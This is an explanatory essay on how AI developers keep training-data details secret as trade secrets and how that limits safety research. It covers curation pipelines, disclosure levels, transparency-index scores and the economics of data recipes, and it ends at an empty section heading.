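# Trade secrecy around AI training data and its cost to public safety research

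## What do developers keep secret, and what do safety researchers need to know?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is trained on a corpus, a collection of text and other data. Its developer assembles the corpus and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the text well. The corpus shapes the knowledge a model acquires and much of its behavior, but the companies that build the most capable models publish little about it. They typically name broad kinds of sources and a few cleaning steps. They rarely release the documents, the proportions of each source, or the rules they used to remove text.

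Safety researchers have practical reasons for wanting these details. For example, a model may not explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen because its developer removed the relevant texts before training, or because the developer later trained it to refuse. The two kinds of model behave much the same in ordinary use, but if a user gets around the refusal, the model that learned from those texts is much more likely to give dangerous instructions.

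### From web page to model

Suppose a microbiology lecturer posts course notes online about how a respiratory virus passes between hosts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail what can happen to such a page. The paper's model, built mainly at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is fully open, meaning the institute released its parameters, training code and training data. Developers call choosing, filtering, weighting and ordering the text "data curation", and the order of these steps varies somewhat between developers.

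A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, first has to reach the page. Ettinger and colleagues started from 104 web snapshots from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes its crawls, so anyone can check whether they include the lecturer's page. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs its own crawler. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a public summary of that model's training data, gives the collection period as March 2024 to July 2026 and describes the content as "most forms of publicly available online data". A developer could publish every web address it collected, but large developers usually publish only dates, crawler names and instructions for opting out.

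Software then strips away menus, advertisements and formatting code. Developers are fairly open about this step, perhaps because the tools are public, but they normally keep the extracted text private. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), names a tool called Trafilatura. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a customised version of the same tool, with a separate process for formulas, code and tables. The choice of extraction method may determine whether a table of transmission rates in the lecturer's notes survives.

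Most pages go no further. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents and cut them to 38.8 billion with simple rules about length, symbols, repetition and language. Deduplication then brought the total down to 9.7 billion. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, the software breaks each document into short overlapping runs of text and treats the document as the set of those runs. The similarity of documents A and B is

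J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of runs they share divided by the number that appear in either. Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take far too long. A method called MinHash scrambles the runs with a random function and records only the smallest resulting value for each document. The probability that A and B have the same smallest value equals J(A, B), so a modest number of such values is enough to pick out likely copies.

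If other sites had copied the lecturer's notes, Ettinger and colleagues would have kept the most recently crawled version. A developer could disclose its similarity threshold and the number of copies it left in, which both matter to anyone studying whether a model recites its training text. Commercial developers tend to mention deduplication but leave out the settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a system card (a developer's published account of a model and its testing) from June 2026, lists deduplication and classification as examples of its cleaning methods, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* has a similar list.

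The next step is a quality filter, whose results depend on the examples the developer chose. Ettinger and colleagues trained a small classifier to prefer text resembling chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, using ordinary web text for contrast. A lecturer's terse notes might well score below a chatty article about the same virus. Outsiders can test this because the institute released the classifier. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* describes screening for "fluency and content completeness", which is too vague for a reader to work out how the notes would score.

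Safety researchers would most like to see the safety filter. For web pages, Ettinger and colleagues list a blocklist of spam and adult sites but no filter for weapons knowledge, so the lecturer's notes would probably pass. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes a classifier that detects "policy-prohibited data". Google mentions safety filtering for pornographic content, violent content, and material that violates laws on child sexual abuse. Whether either filter would catch notes on viral transmission depends on the written definition of prohibited material, the examples used to train the classifier, and the score at which it discards a page. Developers could publish all of these, along with error rates and the number of pages removed, but they usually do not. They have a fair reason to withhold some of this information, since a list of deleted documents about weapons would show anyone who wanted to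 build one what to read.

The surviving text does not enter training in the proportions in which it exists. Developers choose a data mixture, the share that each source or kind of data contributes. In Olmo 3, academic PDFs made up 13.6% of the mixture, computer code 6.9% and Wikipedia with Wikibooks 0.04%, while web pages supplied most of the rest. To find good proportions, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures, about five models for every category of text, and measured how well each predicted the answers to a set of test tasks. From the results they fitted a formula fₜ(w) for each task t, which estimates the prediction error for any list of proportions w. They then looked for the w that minimises the average error over m tasks,

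(1/m) Σ fₜ(w), subject to wᵢN ≤ r nᵢ,

where N is the planned size of the corpus, nᵢ the amount of text available in category i, and r the number of times they were willing to repeat a category, roughly four to seven.

The search sharply raised the share of science and software pages. If the topic classifier filed the lecturer's notes under science, the model would be trained on a higher share of similar text than the raw web contains. This would happen because science text raised test scores, even if nobody had made a decision about virology. A researcher who wants to know why a model is good at biology would therefore need the proportions as well as the sources. Anthropic calls its own combination a "proprietary mix".

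In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict each next token of this text. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model, including later stages, took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. They released intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training that let researchers see when it learned a piece of knowledge. Commercial developers generally keep such checkpoints and the order of their training data secret.

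Post-training shapes behaviour through example answers, ratings by people or other AI systems, and practice tasks. Refusals to discuss the lecturer's subject would mostly come from this stage. The Allen Institute published its post-training datasets. Anthropic describes "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" meant to make the assistant behave in line with the values set out in Claude's constitution. The company could also publish the example conversations and the instructions to raters. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists training data and methods among the undisclosed facts about the two models covered by that system card.

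### What makes it a trade secret

Much of what developers withhold about their training data could qualify as a trade secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 requires the owner to have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's directive of the same year sets nearly the same test. The American statute covers compilations, so a corpus made entirely of public pages can qualify if the developer keeps secret which pages it used and in what proportions.

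The owner of a trade secret can sue someone who took the information by theft, deception or breach of confidence, or who used it knowing that someone else had taken it that way. The owner has no claim against a rival that arrives at the same data mixture through its own experiments. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge in California recently dismissed xAI's suit because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees.

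A patent, by contrast, requires the inventor to publish a description good enough for a skilled person to carry out the invention. In return, the inventor gets a right, normally for 20 years from filing, to exclude even people who invent it independently. A trade secret has no fixed term but ends when the information becomes public. Copyright arises automatically when a work is created, as Shen, Liu and colleagues note in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), and it covers the expression of an idea, not the method. It therefore protects the lecturer's notes as soon as she writes them, but not a developer's filtering threshold. In Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, attorneys link the turn to trade secret litigation to the relative lack of other intellectual property protection for AI.

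A developer that posts its data mixture online permanently loses the secret, but one that shows it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement can keep it. Courts decide whether information qualifies as a trade secret when a dispute arises, and no office certifies it in advance. Where no law requires disclosure, a developer can stay silent without proving that any of its information would qualify.

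### Five levels of disclosure

"Transparency" about data can mean anything from a paragraph on a website to a download of the entire corpus. Shen and colleagues at Stanford University separate five levels of transparency and match them mainly to aims such as privacy, copyright and fair treatment of data workers. The aim on their list closest to safety is detecting train-test overlap, which occurs when the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. The same levels also work for safety questions more generally.

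| Level | What outsiders receive | A safety question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of size, sources, synthetic data and processing | Did the developer filter out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and how much did it remove? |
| 1b. Supply-chain information | An account of how the developer obtained the data, with licences, vendors and workers | Who wrote or rated the answers that taught the model when to refuse? |
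| 2a. Membership queries | A yes or no to whether a given document was in the corpus | Did the model train on the questions in a published safety test? |
| 2b. Partial access | Some of the data, or the instructions that generated synthetic data | How much hazardous text got past the safety filter? |
| 2c. Full access | The entire dataset for one or more stages | Does a harmful behaviour disappear if the model trains without a particular set of documents? |

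The training-data laws in California and the European Union require descriptions, which belong to level 1, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that mandates membership queries. Descriptions are easy to provide but very hard to verify. Someone with access only to the finished model cannot confirm that a developer ran the filter it described, because a model may have absorbed a document without reproducing it. Shen and colleagues also point to evidence that models can complete passages word for word even when those passages never appeared in their training data.

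Deciding what counts as a match in a membership query is difficult. An exact search would miss a paraphrased or translated safety test, so the developer could truthfully answer that it found no match. Researchers would need access to the corpus to check that answer.

Reviewers with partial access to a training corpus can estimate how often a filter failed if they get a large random sample, but not if the developer selects a handful of documents for them. Even then, if they read 10,000 random documents and find nothing hazardous, they can only be 95% confident, by the usual statistical rule, that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That rate would still allow more than a million hazardous documents in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's final mixture, which has 3.87 billion.

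Even a researcher with the full corpus cannot tell from it what a vendor paid its workers. The corpus also omits the text that the developer discarded, which anyone auditing a filter for mistakes would want to read. Ettinger and colleagues partly addressed this omission by releasing the 9-trillion-token pool from which they drew their 6-trillion-token mixture.

### Three ways to check a result

Suppose a company reports that removing certain texts from its corpus made a model less useful to someone building a weapon. Another team could expose programming errors and lucky results by rerunning the study on the same data with the same code, but that requires full access, which secrecy prevents entirely.

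The team could instead repeat the study on equivalent data, by building a corpus of similar composition and applying the same kind of filter. Secrecy makes this harder but not impossible. If the effect appeared again, that would be good evidence that it doesn't depend on one company's data. A failure would be much harder to interpret, because the original finding might be wrong or the new corpus might differ from the original in some way the company never described. The company could remove much of this doubt by describing its sources, filters and proportions in detail, without releasing any of the documents.

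Whether the result holds for a deployed model is a separate question. Anyone with access can question such a model and measure how much dangerous help it gives, even if its training data is secret. But secrecy prevents researchers from tracing a low score to the filter, because the same score could come from refusals, a monitoring system around the model, or an unplanned gap in the corpus.

Hidden training data can also distort test results. Ettinger and colleagues describe this problem in research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually without the training data. Researchers trained such models further, rewarding correct answers, and saw their test scores rise. Where the earlier training data contained the test, spurious rewards could raise scores as much as true ones, so the rise was poor evidence that the method had taught the model anything. Results from a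 safety test would be open to the same doubt if the test had leaked into the training data.

### The concern in the International AI Safety Report

More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, helped prepare the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The report says that companies usually limit what they share about their training datasets, including how they acquire and process the data. It argues that this makes it harder for researchers and auditors to assess how the data affects a model's safety. To show why the information would be useful, it cites experiments in which filtering the data kept models from acquiring dangerous capabilities.

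The report says that secrecy makes research "harder", not impossible, and it does not estimate how much research secrecy has prevented. Bengio and colleagues treat cost as a separate obstacle. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which they judge puts independent replication out of reach. A university that received a leading company's corpus could search it, sample it and train small models on parts of it, but it could not afford to repeat the full run.

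They accept that companies have legitimate reasons for nondisclosure, including protecting intellectual property, keeping a competitive advantage and improving security. But they add that it can also conceal problematic practices, such as training on copyrighted or unlicensed material. Anthropic's system card suggests a further motive. The company limits the help that Claude Fable 5 gives with building pretraining pipelines because it worries about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. A company can have several of these reasons at once, and an outsider usually cannot tell which of them explains a particular omission. For example, a developer with an excellent safety filter may well publish the same sentence about it as a developer with a poor one.

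## How much do developers disclose, and has it changed?

In 2018 two groups of researchers proposed standard ways to document the data behind AI systems. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, borrowed an idea from the electronics industry, where manufacturers describe each component's characteristics and recommended uses in a datasheet. The paper lists more than 50 questions for dataset creators, covering why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should use it for, and who maintains it. Safety researchers would benefit from some of the answers, such as whether the creators kept the raw data as well as the cleaned version.

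Bender and Friedman designed "data statements" for language datasets. In a data statement, the dataset's creators explain how they chose the texts, which varieties of a language the texts represent, and who wrote and labelled them. This is manageable for a few thousand interviews, but nobody can describe the people who wrote billions of web pages.

People who publish datasets took up these ideas more readily than companies that keep their data private. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, encourages contributors to fill in a "dataset card" with similar headings. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, wrote a datasheet for its public corpus, the Pile. Google included one in its 2022 paper on the language model PaLM, and reported that social media conversations made up half of the model's training data, filtered web pages 27% and books 13%. But the practice stayed voluntary.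 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, concluded that the industry "has not yet coalesced around norms for transparency". It also listed data acquisition among the areas where the public knows too little.

### From named sources to broad categories

OpenAI published the training data mixture of its language model GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that 60% of the training text came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, 22% from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 8% from each of two book collections, and 3% from Wikipedia (figures are rounded). It also reported how many times training went through each source, which was about 3.4 times for Wikipedia and less than once for Common Crawl. The paper disclosed that a bug had left some test questions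 in the training data. Retraining would have cost too much, so the researchers measured how much the overlap affected the scores. But the paper identified the book collections only as "Books1" and "Books2" and did not list their contents.

OpenAI stopped publishing such details three years later, with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out dataset construction, model size, hardware and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but did not explain how describing the data could cause harm. The report does say that the data was either publicly available or licensed from third parties, that OpenAI reduced the amount of erotic text in the pretraining data, and that it checked the exam questions used to test the model for overlap with the training data. OpenAI said it planned to give more technical details to outsiders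 who could help it weigh its competitive and safety concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

Meta became vaguer too, even though its Llama models are open-weight. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, compared its reports on successive versions. For Llama 1, in February 2023, Meta named seven sources and their shares:

- Common Crawl, 67%
- C4, a cleaned public dataset derived from Common Crawl, 15%
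- GitHub, Wikipedia and books, 4.5% each
- scientific preprints, 2.5%
- the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 2%

Within two months of Meta publishing the recipe for its training data, the company Together and its partners had followed it to build RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. Authors who sued Meta over copyright also cited what it had written about the books in that data.

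Five months after Llama 1, Meta described the Llama 2 corpus only as a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, in 2024, it again disclosed the makeup of the corpus, but only by broad category: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. It also described its data processing in some detail, which it had not done for Llama 2. Researchers could learn much of how Meta cleaned its web pages, but they could not rebuild the corpus as Together had done for Llama 1, because a category like "general knowledge" does not identify the sources.

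### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A group based mainly at Stanford University has scored major developers on their openness since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies against 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twelve of these cover how a company acquired its data, and three cover how it processed the data. Five more cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether a third party has access to it, and whether outsiders could rebuild it. The other 80 deal with matters such as computing power, risk testing and usage policies.

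The team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports on themselves. It compiled reports on six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then contest its score or disclose more, which raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

| Company and model | Total (of 100) | Change since 2024 | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) |
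|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | +31 | 12 | 5 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | +16 | 7 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | fell by less than 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | −5 | 3 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | −6 | 4 | 0 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | −14 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | new | 2 | 1 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | −29 | 4 | 1 |
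| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | new | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | −37 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | new | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | new | 0 | 0 |

The average total score was about 41. Companies earned 31% of the available points for data acquisition and only 15% for data properties, the lowest share for any major topic. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, and no company adequately reported train-test overlap. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together earned 8 of the 51 points available to them in the two data categories.

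IBM's full marks show that a commercial developer can disclose far more than its rivals do. Wan and colleagues suggest that IBM has an incentive to disclose more because businesses that build products on a model take on some of its risks and want to know what went into it. But IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, a small fraction of what a leading model costs, so its example is weak evidence of what a frontier company would lose by being equally open.

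The points also imperfectly measure what a safety researcher would learn. Wan and colleagues generally still award a point if a contract forbids a company to reveal something and the company says so. Developers earn points on the processing indicators by listing their filters, the filters' purposes and how they implemented them. None of the 20 data indicators covers how much text a safety filter removed or how often it failed.

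Some companies gave reasons for withholding information. Anthropic stated that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary and kept private "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google argued that details about training data could help someone poison the data by planting harmful text where a developer is likely to collect it. For computing power and model architecture, Google feared that disclosure would expose trade secrets and make reverse engineering easier.

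The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this overstates the change. The 2025 edition included four companies that Wan and colleagues had never scored before, all with below-average results. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only five or six points. The team also rewrote the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine stayed the same, and the team made several indicators stricter.

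Direct comparisons of what companies disclosed are better evidence that they have become less open. AI21 Labs gave the size of its corpus as 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral's flagship changed from an open-weight model to a closed one, and the company lost all 15 points it had earned for disclosing data, computing power and other resources. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary.

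Stanford has not yet released a 2026 edition. Wan and colleagues expected its data scores to rise because the European Union now requires a public summary of training data. The 2025 scores predate the EU's power to penalise companies for ignoring the rule, so they are a reasonable baseline for judging the rule's effect.

### What system cards say about data

When a company releases a closed model, it usually publishes a system card or model card with a short passage on training data. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, lists public web text, "non-public data from third parties", material from paid contractors, conversations from users who opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, lists public internet data, "information that we partner with third parties to access", and information from users, human trainers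 and researchers. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, describes a large collection covering "a wide range of domains and modalities", where "modalities" are types of data such as text, images and audio.

Users can learn from these passages, for instance, that their conversations with a chatbot may end up in training data. But none of the three companies names a third party that supplied data or says what share of its data came from any source, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.

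The cards give far more detail about tests of the finished model than about its training data. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Outsiders cannot trace that result to the training data without knowing what Anthropic filtered out.

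Anthropic's more recent cards seem to follow the same pattern. Mowshowitz's newsletter concentrates on what is new in each release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), his review of the company's November card, he headed his notes on the training section "The Usual Model Training Summary".

### Comparing successive releases

The Index changed so many of its questions in 2025 that it is hard to use for tracking disclosure over time. Islam and Zaman avoided this problem by applying the same 24 indicators, all from the 2025 Index, to old and new models. They used them only for pretraining. Seven indicators cover data acquisition, three cover processing and five cover data properties. The other nine cover computing power, training methods, parent models and train-test overlap.

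Their audit covers 41 entries from 17 model families and uses documents they found up to 29 August 2026. An entry is either a single release or a group of variants that the developer documented together. Twenty-seven entries are open-weight and 14 are fully open. An AI model, GPT-5.6, drafted the scores, and both authors then checked every one against the documents. The second author could see the first author's decisions, so the audit can't show how often two people scoring independently would agree.

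Open-weight entries scored an average of 5.19 out of 24 (range 1 to 10), while fully open entries averaged 16.07 (range 14 to 18). Ten families had more than one entry, which allowed 24 comparisons between a release and the next one on the list. The score fell in 11 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven.

| Family | Developer | Scores out of 24, in order of release |
|---|---|---|
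| Llama | Meta | 10, 6, 8 |
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| Gemma | Google | 5, 5, 4 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| Phi | Microsoft | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Mistral | Mistral | 1, 1, 3 |
| OLMo (fully open) | Allen Institute for AI | 15, 17, 17 |
| K2 (fully open) | LLM360 | 17, 15 |
| Marin (fully open) | Marin project | 16, 16 |

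The change in a family's score from one release to the next is

S₂ − S₁ = G − L,

where G is the number of indicators that only the later release meets and L the number that only the earlier one meets. Across all 24 comparisons Islam and Zaman counted 28 gains and 38 losses. The net loss of ten points works out at less than half a point per release, so the decline in this sample is mild. It is also uneven. Comparing each family's first entry with its last, six families scored lower, two higher and two the same. DeepSeek declined most steadily. With DeepSeek-V3, for example, it lost the points for describing how and why it processed its data.

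A model's total score can stay the same or rise even when it loses points on some indicators. Llama 3.1 scored two points more than Llama 2, mainly because Meta described its data processing again, but it lost the points for the languages in the corpus and for data from Meta's own services. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, although OLMo 3 gained three indicators and lost three others.

A developer can lose a point without becoming more secretive. Islam and Zaman counted earlier documentation only if the developer stated that it still applied, so a company that kept using the same filter without saying so would lose the point. They recommend that developers list, for each new release, which earlier descriptions still apply. This would take little work and would reveal nothing new to a competitor.

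Developers disclose the size of their data more often than any other fact about it. Of the 41 entries, 37 met the indicator for size, but only three met the indicator for subject areas and two met the indicator for languages. Among the 27 open-weight entries, ten listed the data processing methods and six explained how the developer carried them out. None described the data well enough for outsiders to rebuild it. Someone studying a typical open-weight model can find out how many trillions of tokens it was trained on, but usually not how the developer decided what data to discard.

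### How far to trust the audit

No entry met the strict indicator for train-test overlap, which requires a developer to report the overlap for every capability test whose results it publishes. For Llama 3.1, Meta searched its training corpus for runs of eight tokens that also appeared in the tests, and published the results for major tests. Llama 3.1 still scored zero because Meta left some tests out. Islam and Zaman accept that such partial reporting is useful.

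A zero on this indicator matters much less for the fully open models, because anyone can search their data for test questions. Even OLMo 3, whose data anyone can download, scored zero on the indicator for third-party access to the data, because it requires the developer to name an outside organisation that has access.

The gap between the two groups comes partly from how they were defined, as Islam and Zaman acknowledge. They sorted models by whether developers had released code and data, or enough information to rebuild the data, and two of the indicators give points for the same things. Another four cover user data and licensed data. Developers can earn points on these by stating that they used none, which is easy for projects that rely on public datasets. Without those six indicators, fully open entries would still score about twice as high as open-weight ones, averaging about 10.2 and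 5.0 out of a possible 18.

More seriously, the audit leaves out closed models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, so it cannot show whether their developers have become more secretive. It also generally requires a technical report, which excludes models with very poor documentation. Llama 4 is not included, and if it were, Meta's partial recovery after Llama 2 would probably look less encouraging.

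Two other surveys found similar gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models. It found full documentation of data curation for seven models and no account of measures against unsuitable training data for 20.

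## What would a competitor gain from knowing the data recipe?

A data recipe is the set of filters, thresholds, proportions and processing steps that turns raw text into a corpus. The commercial argument for keeping it secret is that a developer runs many experiments to find a good recipe, but a rival could copy it by reading a few pages. A patent would protect it poorly, and the rival's finished model would show few signs of the copying. If these claims are true, secrecy makes business sense even for a company with no wrongdoing to hide.

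Mattioli (2014), in *Disclosing Big Data*, made most of this argument eight years before ChatGPT appeared. He interviewed people whose organisations prepared large datasets. One firm, DataSift, had compiled a list of America's most popular athletes for a clothing maker. It counted how often people mentioned each player online, then used human judgement to tell praise from criticism. A customer who saw only the list could not work out how the firm had made those judgements.

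Mattioli concluded that patent law gave such firms little reason to disclose their methods. A US appeals court had ruled in 2005 that a patent claim cannot depend on one person's subjective opinion, and methods that avoid this problem might still be too abstract or too obvious to qualify. One interviewee said his company rarely filed patents because they were expensive and time-consuming. Mattioli also drew on an older economic rule that secrecy is better than a patent when the owner can keep the secret for longer than others would need to discover it.

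Part of this argument applies less well to today's developers, because many modern filters are classifiers with numerical cut-offs, which a patent applicant could describe precisely. But infringement has become harder to detect. The customers Mattioli described at least had the dataset, whereas a competitor usually has only a model trained on it. A developer that patented a filter would have to prove that a rival was running it on private computers.

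Secrecy about data preparation harms society because rivals repeat each other's experiments. Mattioli noted that reverse engineering, which is legal, had revealed some of software companies' secrets, but that it can't reveal how data was prepared. He considered giving data producers a new exclusive right over the use of their data in return for disclosing how they had prepared it. He found serious drawbacks in this proposal and offered it mainly to start a debate.

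### Costly to find, cheap to copy

Developers can test filters on small models, much as the Olmo 3 team tested mixtures. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) covers 23 recipes, including four that vary how much repetition a filter allows and six that vary the ratio of higher-quality to lower-quality pages. The best recipe for small models may not be the best at full size, so a careful developer also pays for some larger trials.

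Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, give enough detail about their own recipe to estimate what one trial costs. Researchers commonly approximate the compute for a training run as

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A trial with 530 million parameters and 10.6 billion tokens takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The largest model in *FLUX* took about 1.2 × 10²¹, so 36 trials would cost as much as one full run. A leading company's final run is many thousands of times larger, which makes trials of this size almost free for it. It spends far more on skilled staff and on the larger trials that confirm a result. A small company would therefore gain more from a stolen recipe, relative to its budget, than a rich one.

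Competitors can easily copy a published recipe. DataComp-LM (DCLM), an academic project from 2024, released its quality classifier, and Gowtham and colleagues used it directly in their own pipeline. *CuraWeb* (2026) applied the early processing steps of DCLM and of FineWeb, a public corpus from Hugging Face, to twelve years of Common Crawl. Those steps cut 184.9 billion documents to 39.1 billion before *CuraWeb* applied its own methods. Running the DCLM pipeline took Gowtham and colleagues about 296 processor-hours per terabyte of input, a small amount of computation compared with training a large model.

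A competitor that learns only the cut-off for a data filter gains a useful starting point but may still need to adjust it. DCLM keeps pages that its classifier scores at 0.018112 or above. When Gowtham and colleagues added a second classifier that could restore pages the first had rejected, they got the best results by raising DCLM's cut-off to 0.025119.

Competitors can use general ideas with less tuning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that common filters would remove 80–88% of the tokens in its web pages on science, code and mathematics. That came to about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the unique text in the training mixture. Beam's developers sorted pages by subject before filtering and gave each subject its own filters. Any competitor that had been discarding this material could adopt the idea as soon as it read the report.

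### How much compute a better recipe saves

A new model often has better data, more data and a better design at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to its success. DCLM dealt with this by asking participants to use the same training code and compute, and to change only the data. In a similar comparison, Gowtham and colleagues trained models of the same size, each on 60 billion tokens from FineWeb, DCLM or FLUX.

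On MMLU, a four-option exam on which guessing scores 25%, the three models got 29.88%, 31.98% and 32.14%. The difference between FLUX and DCLM is too small to mean much. It was larger on the combined score for nine tests, where FLUX reached 51.92% and DCLM 50.48%. The FLUX model had already matched DCLM's score after 39 billion tokens. The reported compute implies that both models had about 3.4 billion parameters, so the cost of reaching 50.48% was roughly

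DCLM: 6 × 3.4 billion × 60 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ operations,

FLUX: 6 × 3.4 billion × 39 billion ≈ 8.0 × 10²⁰ operations.

The saving is 34.4% when calculated from unrounded figures. That would be about $950,000 of Olmo 3's estimated $2.75 million training cost, or about $34 million on a $100 million run. A result from such a small model may not hold at that scale, so these sums are only illustrative.

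Only a rival still using DCLM's data would save this much, and a rival whose own recipe is equally good would save nothing. A secret recipe's value is its advantage over the best recipe a competitor already has or can download. Researchers keep improving the free recipes, so a company that privately matched DCLM in 2024 has little left to protect.

The full 34.4% may also be too high. Gowtham and colleagues built FLUX themselves, and one of its two classifiers favours pages that resemble practice questions from the same nine tests they used for scoring. This could raise the scores without making the model better at much else. An earlier comparison avoids this problem by leaving out both classifiers, and there the filtering rules alone raised the score by about one point. With 530 million parameters, the model trained on FLUX scored 45.45, against 44.40 for DCLM and 44.31 for FineWeb. FLUX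 also kept 9.7% more text than DCLM.

Better data can also make a model cheaper to run. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compares pairs of models that answer questions about images. Each pair had the same language model, training method and tests, and differed only in how the data was curated. The models with curated data tended to give shorter answers, and at equal answer length they answered correctly about 17.6 percentage points more often. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) also reports higher accuracy and lower running costs at equal training compute, for models with one to four billion parameters.

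A developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time someone uses it, so for a popular product the saving on running the model could exceed the saving on training. The curated models in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* are named after Datology, which sells data curation and so has an interest in a large effect. Still, a gap of 17.6 points is hard to explain by favourable presentation alone.

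### Richer companies may need the recipe less

Filtering removes text, and a developer with enough compute might learn something from the text it removed. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this by asking how good a model each dataset could produce if cost were no object. For a dataset D they sought

L*(D) = min ℓ(D, M, N),

where ℓ is the model's error in predicting a separate set of texts, M the number of parameters and N the number of training steps. The minimum is over all values of M and N that they could afford to try.

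Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter, which required a few common English words, kept 50.4% of the text, and the full DCLM pipeline kept 2.1%. With a 15-million-parameter model, four of the five filtered versions stayed ahead of the unfiltered sample. With 330 million parameters or more and enough passes through the data, the unfiltered sample beat all five. Larger models even benefited from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled. The researchers suggest that such a page still shows which words belong together.

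At any realistic budget, though, a good data filter still saves compute. Mohri and colleagues project that training on the unfiltered 240-trillion-token pool behind DCLM could overtake training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations. By the formula above, Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took about 10²⁴ operations. At the same price per operation, a run of 10³⁰ would cost more than $2 trillion.

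*Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) distinguishes between a data recipe that lets a model reach a given level of performance sooner and one that raises the highest level the model can reach. A rival with spare chips can make up for lacking the first benefit by training longer, but cannot get the second through spending alone. The experiments used models with at most 1.1 billion parameters, so they cannot show which benefit the leading companies' recipes provide.

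These results concern filters that select for quality. Mohri and colleagues did not test, for example, whether unfiltered models knew more about weapons. If a developer relaxed its filters to gain more text, the added text could include some hazardous pages, and an outsider reading the model's documentation would probably not find out.

### How recipes leak

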